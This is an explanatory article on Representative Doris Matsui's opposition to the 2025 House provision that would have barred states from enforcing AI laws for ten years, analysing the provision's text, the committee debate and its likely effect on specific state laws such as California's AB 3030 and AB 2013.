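# Doris Matsui's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

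## What would the moratorium on state AI laws have done?

Doris Matsui, a Democrat, has represented California's capital, Sacramento, in the U.S. House of Representatives since 2005, according to Greater Sacramento's online biography, *Doris Matsui*. In 2025 she opposed a proposal to ban states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. House Republicans had put the ban, which both sides called the moratorium, into a large tax and spending bill, H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House passed the bill with the ban in it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on July 1, 2025, and the rest of the bill became law three days later, according to law professor Alvin Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026).

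Matsui sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of its Subcommittee on Communications and Technology. The Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui announced that her Democratic colleagues re-elected her to that post in January 2025, and she still held it in March 2026. CBS News (2026) projected that she won another term in Congress in November 2026 against a fellow Democrat, Mai Vang.

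### How the ban came before Matsui's committee

Most contested bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, because ending debate takes three-fifths of senators. Budget reconciliation limits debate time in the Senate, so the majority can reach a final vote without first winning those 60 votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2025). Congress first adopts a budget resolution that gives committees financial targets. The committees then propose changes to the laws in their own areas to meet those targets. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and could pass a reconciliation bill without any Democratic votes.

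The Energy and Commerce Committee's target for the budget package was $880 billion in savings over ten years. It prepared four drafts, on energy, the environment, health and communications. The communications draft began with auctions of radio spectrum, which raise money for the Treasury, followed by Section 43201, which contained the moratorium on state AI laws. Matsui was the committee's senior Democrat on communications.

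Committee members had little time to review the proposal. The committee published its plans on Sunday, May 11, 2025, and set the markup for the following Tuesday afternoon, according to *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* from the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. At a markup, a committee debates a bill's text, votes on amendments and decides whether to send the bill on.

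The Byrd Rule, which the Senate first adopted in 1986, lets any senator object to material in a reconciliation bill that is "extraneous" to the budget. *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists six kinds of extraneous material, two of which bear on the AI moratorium. The first is a provision that changes neither federal spending or revenue nor the terms on which the government spends or collects money. The second is a provision whose budget effects are "merely incidental" to the rest of what it does. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill survives. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, a threshold that reconciliation otherwise avoids.

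The Byrd Rule does not apply in the House, but House drafters write with it in mind. In *Policy analysis*, an IAPP article, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan said he thought the committee had deliberately put the moratorium in the same section as new federal spending on AI. It seemed to him that the committee was preparing to argue that differing state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI and so make it harder for the government to buy good systems. He expected critics to find the link contrived.

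### The money, the ban and the definitions

Section 43201 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) began with spending. Subsections (a) and (b) would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 30, 2035, to replace old business software with commercial AI and automated decision systems, adopt AI models that made its services more efficient, and strengthen its cybersecurity, for instance with automated threat detection. None of this money would have gone to the states or depended on whether they obeyed the ban. Senators later tried tying a version of the ban to broadband funds.

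For ten years after the bill became law, subsection (c)(1) would have barred any state or "political subdivision" of a state, such as a county or city, from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. If the final act had kept the ban, it would have lasted until July 2035.

The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. It would not have repealed those laws or stopped legislatures from passing new ones. The text did not distinguish laws by date, so the ban covered those already in force as well as later ones. It set no penalty for a state that enforced its laws anyway. A company facing state enforcement would presumably have gone to court and used the federal ban as a defence.

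How much the sentence covered depended on the definitions in subsection (d). The subsection took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a federal law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. An "AI model" was a software component that uses AI to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. The definition of "AI system" was much wider and included any data system, software, hardware, application, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. A car or a hospital scanner with one AI component would count as an AI system under that wording.

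An "automated decision system" was any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". It therefore did not have to involve AI. A formula that a bank derives from past loans and uses to score new applicants would fit, even if the formula were decades old. Zweifel-Keegan noted that draft California rules of the time referred to systems that replace human decisions. The federal definition also covered systems that only influence them.

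Under the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. This is common, and usually happens because Congress has written a federal rule that conflicts with state rules. But Section 43201 would have halted state regulation without offering a federal substitute, as Hung points out, and it gave no agency the job of writing one. Zweifel-Keegan therefore considered the moratorium short of true preemption, a fallback for a Congress that had not agreed on its own rules. For state regulators, the practical effect would have been much the same as preemption.

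### The exceptions

Subsection (c)(2), under the heading "Rule of construction", described the laws that states could go on enforcing. It had four parts, which covered a law that:

- (A) has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI or making it easier to deploy or operate;
- (B) has the primary purpose and effect of streamlining licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement or reporting in a way that helps people adopt AI;
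- (C) places no substantive requirement on AI, whether on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes, fees or anything else, unless federal law imposes the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on other systems with comparable functions;
- (D) charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like other systems that do comparable work.

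(In each part "AI" stands for all three defined terms, automated decision systems included.)

Part (C) mattered most, but its double negative makes it hard to follow. Suppose a state requires companies to keep records of how their software screens job applicants. The state could enforce that rule against AI if it covered all screening software, including a simple program that only checks whether a form is complete, but not if it covered only screening by AI. A generally applicable law governs conduct whatever technology is involved, and the standard example is a ban on deceptive business practices.

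On this basis Zweifel-Keegan concluded that the drafters meant to leave technology-neutral laws alone, potentially including civil rights, consumer protection and privacy statutes. The ban would have applied to laws specific to AI, such as Colorado's act on high-risk AI systems. In California it would have made more than 20 laws from the previous year unenforceable, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025).

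The text did not settle, though, whether a law had to meet all four conditions to escape the ban or only one. The word "and" joined the conditions, so on a strict reading a law had to meet them all. An ordinary consumer protection law would then fail the first, since no legislature passes such a law mainly to help AI spread. Zweifel-Keegan treated the conditions as separate exceptions. That is more likely what the drafters intended, because on the strict reading the clause about generally applicable laws would have had almost no effect.

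It was also unclear whether the ban would cover general laws, since they might not count as laws "regulating" AI. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favored the moratorium, acknowledged this in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Courts often presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law unless it makes that clear. If judges found the wording ambiguous, according to the paper, this presumption might lead them to confine the ban to laws with AI as their direct subject.

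### What the House changed before its vote

The section the House passed on May 22 differed from the version the committee had published eleven days earlier. A comparison of the two texts from the U.S. Congress shows most of the edits.

The ban now applied to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, rather than just "regulating" it. The added verbs suggested a focus on laws that hold AI back, but "otherwise regulating" kept the ban at least as broad as before. The AI also had to have "entered into interstate commerce", a phrase that tied the ban to Congress's broad power over trade between states. This phrase may also have spared state rules on software that a state agency builds for its own use. Zweifel-Keegan had found the first draft unclear about how states could govern their own systems.

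The largest change was a new exemption for any provision of a state law "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". A spokesperson for the Energy and Commerce Committee told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material and keep criminal penalties for abuses of AI intact. States could therefore still have prosecuted people under AI-specific criminal laws. The exemption did not cover rules backed only by civil fines or lawsuits, the usual tools of consumer protection.

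The drafters also made some minor edits. The Commerce Department's funding would now expire in 2034. They removed the words "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system, probably to little effect, since "tool" and "utility" stayed and the definition of an AI model still covered software. They also merged parts (A) and (B) of the exceptions and joined them with "or", so a law no longer had to meet both. The U.S. Congress text of the House-passed bill kept the "and" that joined these parts to the conditions on substantive requirements and fees.

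A final amendment, in the House Committee on Rules' *House Report 119-113* (2025), narrowed the ban to laws "of that State or a political subdivision thereof". Under this wording, a state could not have enforced its own AI laws, but it could still have enforced federal ones where Congress had authorized it to.

Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Rules Committee voted 8 to 4, along party lines, not to let the House consider it. H.R. 1, the bill containing the moratorium, went to the floor under a closed rule, which bars further amendments, so the full House never voted on the moratorium by itself. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. That result is a poor measure of support for the moratorium, which drew far less attention than the bill's effects on taxes and spending.

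### Where the idea came from

The idea of a moratorium was about a year old when it reached the House. Justin Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traces it to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. In May 2024, Thierer counted more than 700 federal and state proposals on AI and urged Congress to consider a "learning period" moratorium, during which governments would hold off on burdensome new rules. R Street proposed the idea to the Energy and Commerce Committee in written comments. Days before the markup, Thierer and Kevin Frazier argued again in the online publication *Lawfare* that Congress should adopt a moratorium if it could not pass national AI rules.

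Thierer's model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access or online sales. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the same precedent at a hearing the week before the House markup. He credited the 1998 law with helping online commerce grow and described it as a ten-year moratorium, although Zweifel-Keegan notes that its initial term was three years. Cruz then asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period for the states or some other form of federal preemption. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant but liked the idea of a single federal approach with a light touch, and the other three agreed.

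Thierer's proposed learning period would have restrained new federal mandates as well as state ones, but section 43201 of the House text bound only states and localities. On the social network X, during the week of the markup, Thierer defended the moratorium as a pause on new state laws, but the House text also applied to existing ones.

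## What did Matsui say and do in the House committee?

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's markup ran from 2 p.m. on Tuesday, May 13, 2025, to 4:17 p.m. the next day, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). Most of the argument was about cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. By early Tuesday evening, only the chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, had mentioned the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Protesters Disrupt House Markup of Budget Bill Addressing Spectrum, AI* (2025). He described it as "guardrails that protect against state-level AI laws that could jeopardize our technological leadership", while Matsui used "guardrails" to mean the state laws themselves.

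The committee reached the communications text overnight. The committee Democrats' event page, *Markup of 4 Committee Prints, Full Committee* (2025), links to a livestream but has no transcript. The only written records of Matsui's remarks are short quotations in news reports and a few lines in an unsigned summary, *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025). According to the summary, she opened with radio spectrum rather than AI, calling the Republican plan for the money from spectrum auctions a "cash grab" to pay for corporate tax breaks.

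### The two amendments

Matsui's own amendment, COMM8, was also unrelated to AI. It would have withheld the government's authority to auction spectrum until Cabinet secretaries received cybersecurity training. She was responding to reports that senior officials had used messaging platforms such as Signal, which she considered insecure. Richard Hudson, the North Carolina Republican who chairs her subcommittee, said the amendment was "more about politics than security". It failed by 24 votes to 29, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote # 12* (2025).

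Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered the amendment on AI, COMM19, which would have struck the moratorium from the bill. Matsui was among the fourteen other Democrats who joined him in the debate. Hendrix reported that she called the moratorium a "slap in the face to American consumers" and pointed to California laws against harms that federal law did not clearly cover. CalMatters' *Californians Would Lose AI Protections Under Bill Advancing in Congress* also quotes her as saying that Congress should not "shoot ourselves in the foot by stopping the good work states have done".

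COMM19 also failed 24–29, and the committee then approved the communications text 29–24. These votes followed party lines, as did the votes on nearly every amendment that night, so they are weak evidence of what each member thought about state AI laws. At least one Democrat who spoke in the debate agreed with part of the Republican case.

### Obernolte and Peters

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI in the previous Congress, led the defense of the moratorium. "No one believes that AI should be unregulated," he said, but he wanted Congress to write the rules. He argued that much AI deployment is interstate commerce, according to S&P Global (2025), and that differing state rules hurt entrepreneurs most. He called a patchwork of state laws "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI", according to CalMatters. He also worried that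 the rules would change completely every few years as power shifted between the parties. He tied the moratorium to the bill's $500 million for federal AI systems, a link that mattered mainly for Senate procedure.

Obernolte added that nobody wanted the ban to last ten years. According to the summary of the markup, he said it would apply only until Congress passed a law that overrode the states. The ban's text had no such condition, so Congress would have had to end the ban in that law.

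Scott Peters, another California Democrat, thought the moratorium would take the pressure off Congress. He accepted preemption in principle, and said more about his position at a subcommittee hearing on June 4. He argued that rules from 50 states, plus counties and cities, would not work, and that Congress should put the best state and local ideas into one federal standard. But he thought a ten-year moratorium would let Congress take ten years to do so. He would have allowed a pause only for the rest of the current Congress, about a year and a half. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, also a Democrat, favored a pause of two to four years, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025).

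What Matsui would have accepted is less clear. The markup summary records her as opposed to preemption. In June she called for bipartisan federal legislation and objected to the moratorium "especially" because there were no strong federal rules, but she did not say whether a good federal law should override state laws. If she thought it should, she disagreed only slightly with Peters.

### Trust and innovation

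The committee's transcript of the June 4 hearing, *AI in the Everyday* (2025), gives a much fuller record of Matsui's views. The hearing took place thirteen days after the House passed H.R. 1. Matsui spent most of her opening statement on internet access. She accused the Trump administration of holding up the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42 billion fund for high-speed internet, and of cancelling nearly $3 billion in grants for digital skills. She then turned to the moratorium, which she called "misguided and dangerous".

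Matsui argued that safety rules help the AI industry, because people will use AI more readily if they trust it, and will trust it more if there are rules against its harms. Without such rules, according to her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025), "we will harm innovation by damaging consumer trust". The next day, she and a group of California colleagues repeated the point in a letter to Senate leaders, which appears in *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). They wrote that the moratorium rested on the mistaken assumption that the United States could not lead the world in AI if states protected their citizens from it.

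The argument is plausible, but neither document cites a survey or study showing that state AI laws have increased trust or use. Matsui's main evidence was that California, which regulates AI more than most states, is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This shows that AI companies can do well in a state that tends to regulate, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the AI laws, since many of them were enacted only the year before, when a number of these companies were already large.

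Matsui put the question to Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at a Vanderbilt University research center. He replied that responsible companies had no reason to fear laws against deepfakes and scams or laws requiring transparency. She then said that a moratorium and innovation "don't go together at all".

Obernolte had complained about many different sets of rules. Her letter also answered a stronger claim, which he had not made, that regulation itself would make the country lose its lead. It does not discuss what it costs a company to comply with many different sets of rules.

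### The cost of a patchwork

Chip Pickering, a former congressman, made this case in detail at the hearing. He heads INCOMPAS, a trade association for network, energy and technology companies. He said that a startup that builds an AI model hopes to sell it in every state but cannot afford to work through each state's requirements. A large company already has the staff to do this. On this view the moratorium would help small companies against large ones, and Obernolte called it "anti-Big Tech". Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, later made the same argument, saying that a patchwork of state laws gives more power to companies with "armies of lawyers", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*.

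This argument has some merit, because much of the cost of reading a law and setting up a compliance process is the same for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. But supporters offered little evidence of how large the burden was, and Pickering gave no figure for it in his oral testimony. He and other supporters spoke of about 1,000 state bills, most of which would never become law. CalMatters reported that state legislatures passed more than 130 AI bills in 2024. Even that number overstates the conflict, because two laws burden the same company only if both apply to its product, and a rule on election deepfakes, for example, does not apply to hiring software.

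Pickering also spoke for both sides of the market, describing INCOMPAS as representing the leading American technology companies as well as new entrants. Jim Shea was the only witness who headed a small AI company. His company, DeepSig, has 48 employees and makes AI software for wireless networks. Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, asked him what stood in the way of companies like his, particularly in rural areas. Shea asked Congress to keep supporting open standards for wireless equipment and did not mention state AI laws. His answer is weak evidence either way, because few state AI laws would apply to software that sorts radio signals from noise.

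Several Republicans pointed to Europe as a warning. Pickering described its rules as based on permission and said they had pushed AI investment to the United States. This is an argument against strict rules rather than conflicting ones, because the European Union's AI Act is a single law for all member countries. A strict federal law could have the same effect on American companies.

Pickering's closest American precedent was from 1993, when Congress set up spectrum auctions and barred states from regulating wireless companies' rates and entry into the market. He argued that state control would have made the new technology less valuable. But the Federal Communications Commission still regulated the wireless industry, while the moratorium provided no federal regulator for AI.

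Questions from Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, narrowed the disagreement. All four witnesses agreed that a national framework should deal with AI systems that hold sexualized conversations with minors. She then asked about telling consumers when they are dealing with AI. Pickering agreed, provided the rule was federal: "Fifty different State transparency requirements, no." Matsui's point about trust does not rebut his position, since a federal disclosure rule might reassure consumers just as well as a state one. Her point supports state laws only while Congress has not passed its own.

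### States as laboratories

Matsui's second argument does give a reason to let states go first. She called states "laboratories of democracy", which try out policies that Congress can later adopt or avoid. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body, had used almost the same phrase in its letter against the moratorium, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

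The moratorium would have damaged these experiments even though states could still have passed laws. A law that nobody can enforce produces no court cases, no compliance costs, and no change in how companies behave. After ten years, Congress would have had many state AI laws but little idea of how they worked.

In the June 5 letter, Matsui and her colleagues gave the TAKE IT DOWN Act as an example of Congress learning from the states. President Trump had signed the act the month before. It criminalizes publishing intimate images without the consent of the people shown, including images made with AI. It also requires internet platforms to remove them, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Matsui and her colleagues credited "five years' worth" of state efforts to criminalize the sharing of such images.

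State laws came first, so Congress had the chance to learn from them, but the letter does not name a state law that the drafters used or a provision they took from one. The state efforts it describes were criminal laws, while the platforms' duty to remove images is a different kind of rule. Under the House's exemption for criminal penalties, states could also have kept enforcing the kind of law she chose as her example. The letter acknowledges the exemption but objects that it would push states toward criminal penalties where a civil remedy would fit better.

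Her other example was the task force that Obernolte had co-chaired. According to the letter, its report acknowledged the "risks" of a moratorium on state activity and recommended that Congress commission a study of existing federal and state AI laws. Castor went through the report's findings on preemption at the June 4 hearing, and her account supports Matsui's description of the recommended study. But she said the task force found that preemption had benefits, which the letter leaves out, as well as drawbacks. It noted that Congress could set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not.

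Still, the report is awkward for Obernolte. As Castor pointed out, the task force had not proposed a ten-year moratorium, and he was defending one five months after the report came out. The report is less useful as proof that Congress learns from states, because a recommendation to study state laws shows only that members thought there was something to learn.

Ramzanali gave the subcommittee a better example. In the late nineteenth century, he said, railroads charged farmers more for short journeys than they charged large companies to ship goods across the country. States banned the practice, and their laws did not stop the railroads from spreading. Congress later built on those laws and replaced them with federal protections such as the Hepburn Act.

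The laboratory comparison is hard to apply to AI because a company that sells one product nationwide may change it everywhere to satisfy the strictest large state. Josh Becker, a California state senator who opposed the moratorium, saw this as an advantage and told CalMatters that California was "big enough that we can influence the country on our own". Obernolte's side saw it as one legislature setting rules for people who had never voted for it.

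State lawmakers have themselves tried to limit conflicts between state laws. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, told the IAPP that many legislators were working together across state lines to give businesses more certainty. This weakens the complaint about a patchwork, but it also somewhat weakens Matsui's argument, since states that copy one another's laws test fewer approaches.

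## Would consumers and California have lost legal protections?

In the June 5 letter to Senate leaders, Matsui and her California colleagues listed five kinds of state protection that the moratorium would "decimate". The list doesn't name the laws, but a footnote to the first item in her office's copy of the letter cites California's AB 3030 (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, 2025). A second letter, which her office released that November, cites laws from Tennessee, New York City and Utah that match the last three items (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, 2025). The remaining item, on performers' digital replicas, fits two California laws from 2024, AB 2602 and AB 1836.

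Only the first two of the five protections therefore come from California. The footnote to the first is also incomplete, because AB 3030 covers messages to patients, not training data. A different California law, AB 2013, regulates training data.

| Protection | Law | What it requires | Who enforces it | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI open to Californians publish a summary of their training data | State attorney general | January 2026 |
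| Messages to patients | California AB 3030 | Health providers label clinical messages that AI generates | Licensing authorities and medical boards | January 2025 |
| Digital replicas | California AB 2602 | Contracts describe how a studio will use a performer's replica, unless a lawyer or union represented the performer | The performer, in a contract dispute | January 2025 |
| Digital replicas | California AB 1836 | Producers get consent before using a replica of a dead performer | The heirs, by lawsuit | January 2025 |
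| Voice and likeness | Tennessee ELVIS Act | Users of a person's voice or likeness, real or simulated, get permission | The person or heirs, by lawsuit; prosecutors | July 2024 |
| Employment decisions | New York City Local Law 144 | Employers get a yearly bias audit of hiring software and notify applicants | City consumer and worker protection department | 2023 |
| Mental health chatbots | Utah HB 452 | Chatbots disclose that they are AI; companies face limits on selling users' health data | State consumer protection division | May 2025 |

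### AB 3030 under the ban

AB 3030 applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* (2024). The notice goes at the top of a letter or email, stays visible throughout an online chat or video, and comes at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed health care provider has read and reviewed.

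Suppose a doctor in Sacramento uses a commercial chatbot to explain test results and leaves out the notice. The state medical board starts disciplinary proceedings, and the doctor's lawyer argues that H.R. 1 bars them. A judge would then have to work through the text that the House passed, which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces:

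1. **Does AB 3030 regulate AI?** The ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems. California could reply that AB 3030 regulates doctors. But the duty arises only when a doctor uses generative AI, so even a judge who confined the ban to laws directly about AI would probably include it.
2. **Has the AI entered interstate commerce?** A chatbot that a company sells across the country has.
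3. **Does AB 3030 help AI spread?** The ban spared laws that mainly remove obstacles to AI or speed up official procedures for adopting it. AB 3030 adds a duty instead.
4. **Does it put a requirement on AI that comparable systems escape?** California could argue that a notice is a formality and not a "substantive" requirement. That argument is thin, because the text counts even "documentation" as substantive. A doctor who sends the same results with an ordinary form-letter program owes the patient no such notice, so AB 3030 is not a generally applicable law.
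5. **Does breaking it carry a criminal penalty?** The text of AB 3030 names none.

AB 3030 charges no fee, so it meets the ban's separate condition on fees, but that alone is very unlikely to have exempted it. Most AI laws charge no fee, so the ban would have stopped almost nothing if meeting this condition were enough. The conditions on fees and on substantive requirements make sense only if a law had to meet both.

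California would probably have lost, and could not have enforced AB 3030 again until 2035.

If the doctor also told patients that a human wrote the messages, California could sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans fraudulent practices in any business and does not mention AI. A judge would probably find at the first step that this law regulates business conduct rather than AI, so the moratorium would not block it. If the case went further, the law would pass the fourth step because it treats a lie in a form letter the same as a lie from a chatbot. It would fail only under the strict reading of the exceptions, which also required that a law's main purpose be to help AI.

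However, the Unfair Competition Law punishes doctors for misleading patients, while AB 3030 requires doctors to tell them about the AI. California's general law on medical practice bars AI from presenting itself as a physician but does not require doctors to tell patients that they use it, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Without AB 3030, the state would have had to prove in each case that the doctor's silence was misleading.

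### Would general consumer law have been enough?

Jay Obernolte answered the charge about consumer protection at a subcommittee hearing on May 21, the day before the House vote. He told critics to "read the freaking bill" (Hendrix 2025, *Transcript*). He said states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI, including laws on fraud and deceptive business practices. Adam Thierer, who testified at the same hearing, argued that these laws and civil rights laws could already deal with harms from AI. He pointed out that in 2023 regulators under President Biden had claimed the authority to apply such laws to AI, and that the Massachusetts attorney general had said the state's consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI. States could also have passed new rules that applied regardless of the technology used.

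They were probably right about deception law. Obernolte helped draft the moratorium, so his account is also good evidence of its intent, though judges start from the text.

But this did not answer most of the objections to the moratorium that 40 state attorneys general had sent to Congress on May 16. In Privacy Daily's *House Republican*, Obernolte called part of their argument "spurious" because the bill exempted broad consumer protection laws. At the hearing, Kathy Castor read from their list of threatened laws, which covered AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes that mislead voters, algorithms that set rents, and spam calls and texts. Most of these laws are specifically about AI or algorithms, so the exemption Obernolte cited would not have saved them. The later exemption for criminal penalties would have saved some, particularly those on explicit images.

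In a letter of June 23, the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont told Senate leaders that state privacy laws already deal with serious harms from AI, according to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025). MLex's *US state privacy enforcers blast proposed AI moratorium* (2025) reports that the California Privacy Protection Agency joined them in warning that the moratorium could take away rights that millions of Americans "already enjoy".

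Several general privacy laws include rules on automated decisions. One is Colorado's privacy act, which the California Privacy Protection Agency cited in its document opposing the moratorium. The act gives people rights over their personal data whatever technology a company uses, and those rights would probably have survived. It also lets people opt out of automated profiling used in important decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan. A company could have argued that this part regulates automated decision systems and that the state could no longer enforce it. Obernolte's test, whether a law specifically targets AI, is hard to apply to a law that does so in only one section.

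Law firms expected such disputes. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) predicted arguments, and probably lawsuits, over which state laws counted as generally applicable. Hogan Lovells' *US House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement* warned that the ban could stop states from enforcing laws on online safety and age verification. A company could have used the ban to delay an enforcement case even if the state eventually won.

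Amba Kak, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of large AI companies, argued that general laws act too late. She told the subcommittee that consumers would have to rely on slow, expensive lawsuits, which cannot undo some harms. She gave the example of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot from the company Character.AI. The case supports her point about prevention, but the kind of rule on Matsui's list, requiring a notice that the chatbot was not human, might not have saved him.

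Another of Kak's examples supports the other side. She cited the Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa speakers, a practice Amazon had defended as useful for developing AI. The government brought that case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that applies whether or not a company uses AI. A technology-neutral law therefore covered a harm connected with AI, although it was a detailed law about children's data, not a general ban on deception.

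New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, is a clearer example of a protection that general law would not have replaced. The letter says the law makes employers ensure that AI-enabled decisions comply with civil rights laws. Employers already have that duty under those laws, and the ban would probably have left it in place. Local Law 144 adds an independent audit, which compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. Rejected applicants usually have no way of knowing that software scored women lower than men, so without the audit they may never learn that they have a case.

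### The laws on voices and replicas

The ELVIS Act is a weaker example for Matsui. In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, an opponent of the moratorium named it among hundreds of state laws that the ban would "erase". But according to Holland & Knight (2024), the act extends a 1984 Tennessee law on the use of people's names and likenesses to cover their voices, "actual or simulated". A human impersonator's recording could break this rule as easily as one made with AI, so Tennessee could have argued that the rule was generally applicable.

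The text of the act from Right of Publicity Roadmap (2024) also makes unauthorized use a Class A misdemeanor. The House's exemption for criminal penalties would therefore have let Tennessee keep prosecuting people who cloned a singer's voice. It is less certain whether the singer could still have sued, because the exemption covered a provision only "to the extent that" breaking it carried a criminal penalty, and a judge might have read this as protecting only prosecutions.

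California's two replica laws carry no criminal penalty, but they cover computer-generated replicas in general. A studio that recreated a dead actor's face by hand with older graphics software would need the same permission as one that used AI. California could therefore fairly argue that these laws, too, were generally applicable.

They also depend on private lawsuits. The ban applied to enforcement by states, and an heir who sues a film studio is arguably not a state enforcing its law. But the drafters listed "civil liability" among the requirements that a state could not place on AI alone, which suggests that they meant the ban to cover private lawsuits too.

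The ban would probably have stopped enforcement of four of the seven laws: AB 2013, AB 3030, Local Law 144 and Utah's HB 452. The other three had a reasonable chance of surviving at least in part, though Matsui's letter treats all seven as lost.

### Software, state purchases and criminal law

Matsui and her colleagues also argued that the ban's wording on automated decisions "arguably covers any computer processing". That is an overstatement, because the wording covered only software that produces something like a score or recommendation that influences a human decision. It would not have covered a word processor or a program that adds up a payroll.

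The House text's definition was still very broad. It copied the definition of hiring tools in New York's Local Law 144 almost word for word, but without the limit to employment. Local Law 144 also excludes calculators, spreadsheets and databases. AB 1979, a 2026 California bill on AI in health care, uses similar wording and excludes spam filters, calculators and databases, according to the Medical Board of California. The House text had no such exclusions. For instance, a state law aimed at software that recommends rents to landlords would have been unenforceable even if the software used only ordinary statistics.

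The letter's second objection was that states could not have set special safeguards for AI that public schools buy or that agencies use to provide services. "That makes no sense at all," Matsui and her colleagues wrote. Frank Pallone raised the same problem in a statement for the May 21 hearing. The moratorium's text gives them some support, because it mentions procurement only to protect rules that make it easier to adopt AI, which implies that the ban covered procurement rules that make it harder.

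States would still have kept some control. The ban applied to laws and regulations, and it did not require school districts to buy any product. A district could probably have written safety terms into its own contract. In a 1993 case about the cleanup of Boston Harbor, the Supreme Court held that a state acting as a buyer is not necessarily regulating, even when federal law bars it from regulating. A statewide rule requiring every school to test AI tutoring software before buying it would have been much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

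AB 3030 shows how the criminal exemption could have pushed states toward criminal penalties, as Matsui's letter warned. California could have made the law enforceable again by making a missing notice a misdemeanor. Prosecutors, who must prove a case beyond reasonable doubt, would then have handled what is now a matter for medical boards. It is unclear how many legislatures would have gone that far over a missing notice, but the exemption would have given them an incentive to. Such penalties would also have worked against the moratorium's supporters, because small companies that struggle with different civil rules in each state would struggle more with different criminal ones.

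### California's laws in late 2026 and SB 53

California has continued to enforce its AI laws because the Senate removed the moratorium. AB 3030 has applied since January 1, 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), and the Medical Board of California still described it as current law in August 2026.

AB 2013 is in force too, but a court could still block it. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. The company argues that the law violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. It also argues that its training data is a trade secret. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues.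 An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, were already working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The law gives the public modest information. Popular AI uses the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. The summary may show where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but the law does not require a searchable list of works.

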